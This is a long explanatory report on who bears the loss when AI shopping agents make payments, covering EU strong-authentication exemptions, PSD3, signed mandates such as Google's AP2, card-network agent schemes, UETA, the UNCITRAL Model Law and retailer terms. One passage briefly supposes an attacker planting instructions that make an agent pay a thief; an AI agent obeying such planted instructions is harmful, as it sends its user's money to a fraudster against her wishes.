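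The rules for reading an account are much looser. When a customer views her balance and the last 90 days of transactions through a licensed outside service, the bank must authenticate her the first time and then only once every 180 days. An agent connected this way could read her spending every morning for six months after she authenticates once. This is convenient for budgeting, but the agent would also see any medical bills and donations among the transactions.

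### When the bank may skip the question

The European Commission's standards list several exemptions for payments. Each lets the bank skip authentication but does not require it to, so a cautious bank can ask the customer to authenticate every payment.

| Payment | Condition for skipping authentication |
|---|---|
| Low-value remote payment | Up to €30, with a running limit on earlier payments |
| Low-risk remote payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |
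| Trusted payee | The customer has put the payee on a list at her bank |
| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee, after she has authenticated the first |
| Business payment | The company uses a dedicated process that regulators accept as equally secure |

The trusted-payee exemption resembles the "always allow" button on agent platforms. The customer must authenticate herself to add an airline to her list of trusted payees, but the article sets no limit on how much she can then pay it. If she lists the airline after buying an €80 ticket, her agent may later be able to buy the €1,100 one without the bank asking her to confirm.

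The exemption for low-risk payments depends on the provider's own record. Its fraud rate is the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, over 90 days. Money that it later recovers still counts as fraud. The annex to the standards sets these ceilings:

| Largest payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
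|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a bank handles €100 million of remote card payments in 90 days and €50,000 of that is fraud. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, which is under the 0.06% limit, so it may skip authentication for low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €70,000, the rate is 0.07% and the bank must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 until its rate has been at or below the limit for a quarter.

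None of the agent platforms is subject to a rule like this, under which a company loses the freedom to skip questions if its results get worse. But the rate measures fraud, not agents' mistakes. If an agent buys the wrong printer with its user's permission to pay, the bank will probably record an ordinary sale. A bank could therefore keep its exemption even if many of its customers received goods they didn't want.

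The bank must also analyse each payment as it happens. It cannot use the exemption if it detects abnormal spending, unusual information about the customer's device or software, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the customer, or a high-risk location for the payee. An agent that pays from a data centre at three in the morning may trigger several of these checks. Its user could be asked to confirm more payments than someone who shops for herself, at least until the bank learns what the agent normally does.

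Many purchases by agents may be too large for the €30 exemption. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk for Nordic merchants, cites Meta's report that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200. For European purchases of that size, whether the customer has to confirm would usually depend on the bank's fraud rate and its analysis of the payment.

### A run of €28 purchases

The wording of the exemption for low-value payments affects how much an agent can spend without asking the customer. Under Article 16 of the standards, the payment must not exceed €30, and either the previous remote payments since the last authentication must total no more than €100 or there must have been no more than five of them.

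Suppose a customer has just authenticated herself for something else, and her agent then starts buying household supplies at €28 a time.

| Purchase | Total of previous purchases | Number of previous purchases | Within €100? | Within five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | €84 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth | €112 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Sixth | €140 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Seventh | €168 | 6 | No | No |

The article counts only previous payments, so the fourth purchase qualifies even though it takes her spending to €112. The two running limits are joined by "or", so meeting one of them is enough. The exemption therefore stops applying at the seventh purchase, after the agent has spent €168. A bank that tracks only the euro total has to stop using the exemption at the fifth.

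The wording is slightly ambiguous, because "A and B, or C" could also mean that C is enough by itself. A customer's first six payments after an authentication could then be of any size. The article is titled "Low-value transactions", so that reading is surely wrong, and the €30 cap must apply to every exempt payment. An agent can therefore spend at most €180 under the exemption between two authentications, in six purchases of €30.

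If each authentication resets the count, a customer making 30 purchases at €28 would have to confirm four times under the looser test and six times under the euro total, which is tolerable for €840 of shopping. The count includes payments to every shop, so the bank can notice a pattern that no single shop can see. A second card from another bank would have its own count.

However, the customer may not have to confirm the seventh purchase. A €28 payment is also below the €100 ceiling for the risk analysis exemption, so a bank with a card fraud rate of 0.13% or less can use that exemption instead. As long as the bank's analysis finds nothing unusual, the customer might never have to confirm any of the 30 purchases. The running limit forces a confirmation only when the bank cannot use another exemption or chooses not to.

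### Who pays when the bank does not ask

Under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, a party that skips strong authentication can be liable for an unauthorised payment. If the customer's bank does not require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. If the shop or its payment provider fails to accept it, that party must compensate the customer's bank. Under the card networks' rules, the shop's side also generally bears the loss if it asked to skip the check.

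A shop therefore has a reason to compare what it loses from abandoned orders with what it loses from fraud. In an invented example, a shop earns €6 on a €28 order, 3% of customers give up when their bank asks them to authenticate, and one order in a thousand is fraudulent. Authentication costs the shop an average of 18 cents an order in lost profit, while skipping it costs 2.8 cents in fraud, so the shop should request the exemption. On a €400 order with a profit of €40, a fraud rate of 0.5% and the same 3% of customers giving up, authentication costs €1.20 and skipping it costs €2, so the shop should let the bank ask.

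Under PSD2, the party that skips the check risks losing the whole amount. This is a better incentive than the airline had under CHEQ, where a skipped confirmation could leave the customer with most of the loss.

The protection covers only unauthorised payments. If an attacker plants instructions that make an agent send €28 to a thief, and the bank has skipped authentication, the customer has a good claim that she never authorised the payment. If she asks for a water filter and the agent buys one that doesn't fit, she probably authorised the payment, so she has to rely on the shop's returns policy or contract law.

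Cases in between are harder. A customer might tell her agent to spend up to €20 and find that it has paid €28. The test under PSD2 is whether she consented to the payment in the form she had agreed with her bank. Her bank has no record of the €20 limit if she set it in a chat with the agent. She would say she never agreed to €28, and the bank would say it received a normal order from software she had chosen to use.

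Authentication can weaken the traveller's claim against the bank even when it fails to prevent the mistake. If she approves €1,100 to the right airline without noticing that the flight is on the wrong day, the bank can show that she agreed to that amount and payee. If someone steals her card and the payment is authenticated, PSD2 can also leave her with up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she was grossly negligent. A bank that fears claims over agents' mistakes therefore has a reason to authenticate more often than the law requires.

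### The replacement for PSD2

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation and a new directive. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee has since approved the regulation by 45 votes to 2, and the full Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). Parliament can still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

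The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules would start between November 2028 and January 2029. PSD2 will therefore cover agents' purchases for about two more years.

The Paypers' summary of the changes mentions no rule for AI agents, but some of the general rules would still affect them. Banks would have to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the access they have given to outside services, which would help someone who has forgotten that an agent can read her account. A bank would also have to refund a customer in full when a fraudster impersonates that bank, if she reports the fraud promptly and goes to the police. The refund right excludes investment and romance scams, so it would not cover every way an attacker might deceive an agent.

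A duty to monitor payments could matter more. Under the April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026), the payer's bank should check for fraud before it executes a payment, and should refund the full amount if it fails to check and the payment results from fraud. A customer whose hijacked agent paid a thief could claim this refund even if she had approved the payment. She could not claim it if the agent had misunderstood her, because nobody would have committed fraud.

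The new regulation also defines merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which PSD2 does not. These are payments that a shop triggers under an earlier agreement with the customer, such as an electricity bill that varies from month to month. The customer does not have to authenticate each one, so agent developers might want their agents' purchases to count as MITs. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that they do not, because a customer who tells her agent to buy something has triggered the payment herself. An MIT also requires the shop to have its own mandate from the customer, whereas she has usually given her mandate to the agent.

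Berryman, who writes about payment authentication as a practitioner, relies on the law's general wording and cites no regulator's guidance on agents. His reading is persuasive because the text allows the exception only without "any interaction or involvement of the payer", and that hardly fits a customer who has just asked an agent for a pair of shoes. He asks banks whether agents' purchases are already reaching them labelled as merchant-initiated. Shops can include that label in the messages they send to banks, but it records only what the sender claims.

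### Mandates that the user signs in advance

An agent is most useful when it can buy something while its user is asleep or busy, such as concert tickets that go on sale at midnight. Several companies have designed ways for the user to approve such a purchase in advance. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are statements of what the user has approved, digitally signed so that any change can be detected.

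When the user is present, the first version of AP2 works roughly like this.

1. The agent finds the goods, and the shop signs a basket that lists the items and the price.
2. The user's device shows her the basket on a screen that the model does not control.
3. She signs it with a key stored on the device. This creates a cart mandate.
4. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part and that she was present.
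5. The bank approves the payment, declines it, or asks her to authenticate herself.

This is similar to CHEQ, with the shop supplying the description and the user signing it. The cart can also show details that dynamic linking leaves out, such as the size of the shoes or the date of the concert.

If the user will be absent, she signs an intent mandate instead, before the agent has found anything. In the first version, the mandate has fields for the permitted shops, particular products, whether the purchase must be refundable, and an expiry date. It also contains a plain-language description of what she wants, which the agent writes and she confirms. The agent can then buy without her if it finds something that fits.

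Different parties can check different limits. Ordinary code can compare the shop, the product number and the expiry date with the signed fields. The agent first judges whether a pair of shoes is "comfortable for long walks", and the shop is a poor check on that judgment because it wants the sale. A shop that is unsure can require the user to come back and choose. The user's bank sees the amount, the payee and the notice that the user was absent, so it can decline a strange payment, but it may know little about the goods.

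The customer's signature on a mandate is most useful after something has gone wrong. If she signed a mandate for refundable tickets and the agent bought non-refundable ones, she can prove that it exceeded her instructions. Had she given those instructions in an ordinary chat, the only record might be a log that the agent's developer controls. But a signed mandate does not prove that she understood it, and a vague one leaves many choices to the agent. Someone also has to mark a mandate for a single purchase as used, or the agent could present it to two shops and buy the same item twice.

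Visa and Mastercard put more of the control in their own networks. Both announced agent schemes in April 2025, and Birch reports that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July 2026. In both schemes, the agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number, so the number stays private and a stolen token works only for its permitted use.

| Scheme | How the user sets limits | Who can check them before payment |
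|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Signs a basket or an intent mandate | Agent, shop and bank, each for part of the mandate |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Confirms instructions with a passkey, a login key on her device | Visa, by comparing the payment with her instructions |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Authorises a registered agent to use a token | Mastercard and the bank, through the token's controls |

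The networks can enforce a total budget better than a single shop can, because they see payments to all shops that accept the card. To make agents recognisable, Mastercard registers them before they can pay, and Visa has a protocol that approved agents use to sign their requests to shops. Neither scheme covers an agent that disguises itself as a browser and types in an ordinary card number.

### Whether a signed mandate counts as authentication

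A cart mandate can come close to satisfying the EU's rules, because the user sees the final amount and the payee and approves both with a key on her device and perhaps a fingerprint. But the law makes her bank responsible for authenticating her, and the European Commission's standards also make it responsible for the environment in which her credentials are linked to her. A key she created in another company's wallet therefore does not automatically count, and her bank has to adopt it or authenticate her itself.

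An intent mandate has a more basic problem: read literally, the standards don't accept the customer's signature on it as authentication for the later purchase. Dynamic linking requires the bank to tell her the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must match the ones she "agreed to" when she started the payment. If she signs a mandate for running shoes at up to €150 from any shop, nobody knows the exact price or the seller yet.

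One provision partly gets round this by letting a card customer agree to have an exact sum blocked before the final price is known, as hotels and petrol stations often require. The code then refers to the blocked sum. She could perhaps approve a €150 block, but she would have to choose one shop in advance and could not use that money while the agent waited for a discount.

Berryman identifies another route, a standing mandate that the customer gives directly to the merchant. If the customer sets it up remotely and her bank is involved, she has to authenticate at that point, and the merchant can then start later payments without her. This suits a supermarket that her agent uses every week, but it is little help to an agent that searches fifty shops for the lowest price, because she would need an agreement with each.

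Google's AP2 works however the question is settled, because the bank can still ask for authentication when the agent presents a valid mandate. In Europe, an agent whose user is absent can therefore stay within an exemption, use a merchant that already has a standing mandate, or have the user's bank send a notification to her phone, for instance through CIBA. If she doesn't answer at midnight, the tickets may sell out. Under the law's present wording, a €25 ticket might go through without her, but a €600 one normally cannot unless the seller is on her list of trusted payees.

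United States law limits what customers lose to unauthorised payments rather than requiring them to confirm each payment. Regulation E sets these limits for consumers' debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. A customer whose card is stolen loses at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and up to $500 if she waits longer. Her losses can be unlimited if she leaves an unauthorised transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days. There is an exception for people to whom she gave her card or access code. Their transfers count as authorised, even if they exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. This exception was written for relatives and colleagues, and the regulation does not specify whether it also covers software. If it does, a customer who gives an agent her debit card and a $20 limit could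 have to pay for a $1,200 flight that the agent books. In Europe, her bank would normally have had to ask her to confirm the payment first.

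## Who bears the loss when no confirmation was asked

A user asks her agent for one ticket to the 10 p.m. show at a theatre. The agent calls the theatre's API and orders ten non-refundable tickets at $120 each. Neither the theatre nor the agent asks her to confirm. She pays $1,200 and gets nine tickets she doesn't want, so the mistake costs her $1,080.

Payment rules determine whether her bank has to refund her, but not whether she has a valid contract with the theatre for ten tickets or whether the agent's developer owes her anything. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* describes how each party can deny responsibility for such a loss. The theatre filled an order it thought it could trust, and the payment company charged a card through an apparently valid channel. The developer can say that the agent worked within its settings, and the user can say that she never asked for ten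 tickets.

### The US rule on electronic errors

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) allows software to make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. The Act treats such software, which it calls an "electronic agent", as a tool, so the person using it is normally responsible for what it does. UETA is a model law drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999), and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

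As an exception, the second paragraph of Section 10 lets a person cancel an order that resulted from her own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly notify the other side once she learns of the mistake, return what she received, and not have benefited from it.

Suppose the user had gone to the theatre's website herself and accidentally typed 10 in the quantity box. She could cancel the order if the site took it without a confirmation page, but not if a page had first shown her "10 tickets, $1,200". This UETA rule is meant to give sellers a reason to build such pages.

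The agent's order doesn't fit this rule, because the user's own agent, not the user, made the error in dealing with the theatre's software. The drafters' official comment limits the paragraph to human error and leaves errors by the software to other rules.

Some lawyers read the section more generously. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood (2025) give the example of a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and write that customers can reverse a transaction if the assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* offers a similar reading. It would let the user with ten tickets reverse her purchase, but it is hard to reconcile with the text, which applies only when the user herself makes the mistake and the software is someone else's.

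Their reading works better when the seller supplies the assistant. If the user types "10 tickets" to the theatre's own assistant when she means one, she has made an error in dealing with the theatre's software. But if she types "one" and the assistant misreads it, the official comment again excludes her.

The answer may also vary by state. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* keeps the requirement that the individual made the error. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 719.270* refers only to an error "made in dealing with" another person's electronic agent. A Nevada court could therefore decide that a mistake by the user's agent counts, although it might instead follow the drafters' comment.

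Section 10 has another rule, which covers errors by machines as well as people. It applies when the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it. That party can cancel an order if the other would have caught the mistake by following the procedure too. UETA's definition of such procedures includes callbacks and acknowledgments. Suppose the theatre had adopted CHEQ, and the user had set its site to require her approval for orders over $100. If the theatre then sold ten tickets without asking her, she would have a good argument for cancelling. But the Section 10 rule doesn't help her if the theatre never agreed to such a procedure.

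Without one, the general law of mistake applies. Stern and Greenwood summarise the usual test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, and that party must not be the one who bears the risk of it. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be extremely unjust.

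The user would probably fail this test, because groups of ten often go to the theatre and nothing about the order looked wrong. She would have a better case if the agent had added a note that the booking was for one person. The theatre could also argue that anyone who uses an agent accepts the risk of its mistakes, a question Stern and Greenwood leave open.

### Whether an agent can press the order button

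Under Article 8 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges, when placing her order, that she will have to pay. Lewis Silkin's *CJEU considers what an online order button should tell consumers* (2024) explains that an order button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the contract does not bind the consumer.

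The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in May 2024 that an online order button itself must state the duty to pay, even if the customer may never owe anything (Baldari, 2024). Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies online order buttons must indicate that the consumer is assuming* describes a tenant who hired an agency by clicking a button that did not mention payment. The agency would charge him only if it succeeded in helping him against his landlord.

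A browser agent can click a button that the theatre has labelled on its website as the law requires, and the theatre may not know that software clicked it. When an agent calls an API instead, there is no button to click. Busch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that it is unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the duty to pay on a consumer's behalf or whether she must confirm separately.

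It can reasonably be argued that the agent can commit the user to pay by clicking the button, since she told it to buy a ticket and knew that tickets cost money. Against this, the label is there to warn a person who is about to owe money, and an agent that clicks the button doesn't pass on the warning. This objection is much stronger if the user asked only for the price and the agent bought tickets anyway, since she then never agreed to pay for anything.

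Neither answer works well for the ten tickets. If the agent's acknowledgement doesn't count, the contract does not bind the user, so she can refuse even the ticket she wanted. If it does count, the order-button rule does not protect her from paying for all ten, because the label concerns only the duty to pay, not the quantity.

Busch wants the law to clarify that an agent can give the acknowledgement. He also suggests that the law could require renewed human confirmation above a certain price or for certain products. With a $500 threshold, for example, the user would have had to confirm the $1,200 order but not the $120 one she wanted. She could then have caught the mistake, and agents could still make small purchases on their own.

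The present rule also puts the burden on the seller, who has little control over the agent. CMS's *AI shopping agents* notes that the United Kingdom's version applies to the seller and not directly to the agent's developer. A developer could break the rules on unfair commercial practices if its design prevents sellers from complying. Otherwise, the theatre could lose the sale because someone else's agent did not show the user a message.

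### The UN's rule for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is binding only in countries that adopt it into their own law.

Under Article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to assign it. This applies even if the result was unexpected, so the order for ten tickets counts as the user's.

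Article 8, which countries may leave out, can still prevent the theatre from relying on that order. It applies if two conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The theatre knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

The user may struggle to meet either condition. According to the guide, information she received about the system may affect what she could reasonably have expected, so a developer's warning that its agent sometimes gets quantities wrong could count against her. And the theatre saw only what looked like an ordinary group booking.

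Her position would improve if the order came with evidence of what she wanted. Under Google's AP2, the system of signed mandates for agents' purchases, she could sign a mandate for one ticket. A theatre that received it with an order for ten could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake. The mandate would also help her under the US law of mistake. But sellers of non-refundable tickets therefore have a reason not to accept mandates, unless courts hold that they should have asked for one.

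The theatre could also exclude Article 8 in its terms, because the article applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". UETA doesn't let the parties exclude its rule on human error or the law of mistake. The Model Law leaves to other law any claim the user has against the agent's developer.

English law may produce a different result. According to Pinsent Masons, a contract made by an AI agent binds the user only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. An instruction to buy one ticket gives no actual authority to buy ten. The theatre would have to show that the user had made the agent appear to have that authority, perhaps by giving it an access token that allows group bookings.

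Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes a broader argument by the legal scholar L. H. Scholz that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to create a contractual promise. On this view, a user who says "get us some tickets for Friday" might not have to pay for any tickets the agent buys. That would reward careless instructions and make sellers wary of every agent.

The European Commission has considered using the Model Law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in August that its options also included recommendations and voluntary contract terms. UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute are already working on model terms for businesses, and the Institute expects legislation to take time, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

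### What companies put in their terms

Target, an American retailer, changed its terms in March 2026 to cover a shopping assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. Target considers purchases made by an agent the customer has authorised to be "transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reports. Target does not guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", according to a copy of the terms archived by ConductAtlas (2026). Under the same copy, customers are responsible for reviewing the agent's activity and promptly reporting anything they believe is unauthorised.

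Target customers can still return or exchange purchases made by the agent, a company spokesperson said, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant*. A customer with nine unwanted kettles can therefore probably take them back, and Futurism's *Damaged Goods* goes too far in concluding that customers will pay for any mistake the agent makes. Target's terms also cannot remove the rights that UETA protects. But if a theatre used the same terms and gave no refunds, reviewing the order afterwards would not get the user her money back.

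Agent developers also try to avoid liability. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover the cost of claims against the company. Stern and Greenwood found that many suppliers of language models put much of the liability on the companies that build agents with them. These terms pass the risk from the supplier to the developer and then to the user, who has the least control over how the agent works. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might not enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on users.

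A resource provider can write API terms that treat every call made with a valid token as the customer's own. Existing law makes this fairly easy. The Model Law first applies any method the parties have agreed on for attributing an action. UETA lets a seller prove who placed an order by showing that its security procedure works. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the US payment rule on shared cards and access codes to AI agents, with a similar result.

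If the theatre's terms treat a valid token as proof that the user wanted all ten tickets, they make her responsible for every mistake the agent makes.

American Express has reportedly taken on some of this risk instead. According to Ergomania, a design company, it introduced protection in April 2026 for cardholders charged because of a registered agent's error, provided their intent to purchase had been authenticated. If the user's authenticated request was for one ticket, she might therefore recover the $1,080.

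### Official guidance on when to ask

On 22 January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced guidance for organisations. Under the framework, they should limit agents' access to tools and data and define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*.

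The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or use someone else's, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The company offering the ticket-buying agent could follow it by requiring approval for every non-refundable purchase over $200. The theatre only receives the agent's order, so the guidance isn't aimed at it. The framework doesn't bind anyone because it is a best-practice guide, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

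The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 will require suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Article 26 will require organisations that use the systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

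An agent that buys theatre tickets would not normally be high-risk. Even if it were, these duties would fall on the company that supplies the agent and any organisation that uses it. In the Act, "provider" means the supplier of an AI system, not the organisation whose API the system calls. The theatre would therefore have no duty under these articles to hold an order until a person approved it.

### Putting the loss on the cheapest avoider

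Neither set of rules settles who should pay. Another approach is to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, an argument the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents. If that party has to pay, it has a reason to take the precaution, which lowers the total cost of mistakes and their prevention. UETA's drafters reasoned similarly when they wrote that a party who skips an agreed security procedure "was in the best position to avoid the problem".

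The cost of preventing one mistake is:

c / (p × d)

Here c is the cost of the precaution per order, p is the chance that an order is wrong, and d is the share of mistakes the precaution catches. In the table, 0.5% of orders are wrong and asking the user costs 50 cents. The detection rates for the prompts come from Yan's study and Anthropic's experiment, and the other figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost per order | Mistakes caught | Cost per mistake prevented |
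|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code compares the quantity with the user's request | $0.05 | 70% | $14 |
| The theatre allows free cancellation for an hour | $0.20 | 90% | $44 |
| The user gets a clear prompt | $0.50 | 60% | $167 |
| The user gets a prompt after answering 50 others | $0.50 | 5% | $2,000 |

With a loss of $1,080 per mistake, any of the first three precautions is worth taking. The developer's check is the cheapest, so by this argument the developer should bear the loss. The developer would still pay for the 30% of mistakes its check missed, an average of $1.62 per order, but could add that to its price. If the user bore the loss instead, they would face a small chance of losing $1,080.

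This result is hard to reach under current law. UETA's error rules and the Model Law deal with the buyer and the seller, but the developer usually isn't a party to the sale. The user would have to bring a separate claim against the developer, and the developer's terms may exclude that claim.

The cheapest avoider also depends on the kind of mistake. Code can easily detect that an order for ten tickets doesn't match a request for one, but it cannot check for a preference the user never mentioned. The user can prevent that second kind of mistake more easily than the developer can, by giving a clear instruction or reading a prompt. If the developer always had to pay, users would have less reason to do either.

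A court could hardly estimate all these costs in a dispute over $1,080. It would be more practical for lawmakers to set rules for common cases, such as a rule that the developer pays when the user clearly requested one quantity and the agent ordered another.

### Reversible orders and ignored prompts

The loss can shift to the user if the order is reversible. Suppose the theatre emails her a receipt for ten tickets and lets her cancel the extra nine for free within 24 hours. She can avoid the whole loss with two minutes' work, so if she reads the receipt and does nothing, she should pay. UETA's requirement of prompt notice follows the same logic.

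This assumes she knows about the order. If the receipt goes to an inbox that her agent reads and sorts, she may not see it until the 24 hours are over. The developer could then have avoided the loss more easily than she could, by alerting her to the purchase.

The theatre decides whether to offer this option, much as Railway chose to make deletions reversible after the PocketOS incident. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but the Consumer Rights Directive makes an exception for leisure events on a set date, so this right would not cover a theatre ticket.

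A user who ignores a confirmation prompt can also end up bearing the loss. If her phone shows "10 tickets, $1,200, non-refundable" and she taps yes without reading it, she has missed an easy chance to prevent the mistake, and her legal position is weaker. Stern and Greenwood say a customer who could have corrected an error but chose not to has arguably accepted the transaction.

If a confirmation prompt came after fifty trivial ones, the developer could have prevented the mistake more easily than the user, by asking fewer questions. The developer is also at fault if the prompt says only "Complete your booking?", because the user cannot notice a wrong quantity that the prompt doesn't show.

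A user's confirmation should count against her only if the prompt clearly showed the quantity and price and was not hidden among dozens of others. The developer should have to prove both conditions, because it can log the wording and number of its prompts.
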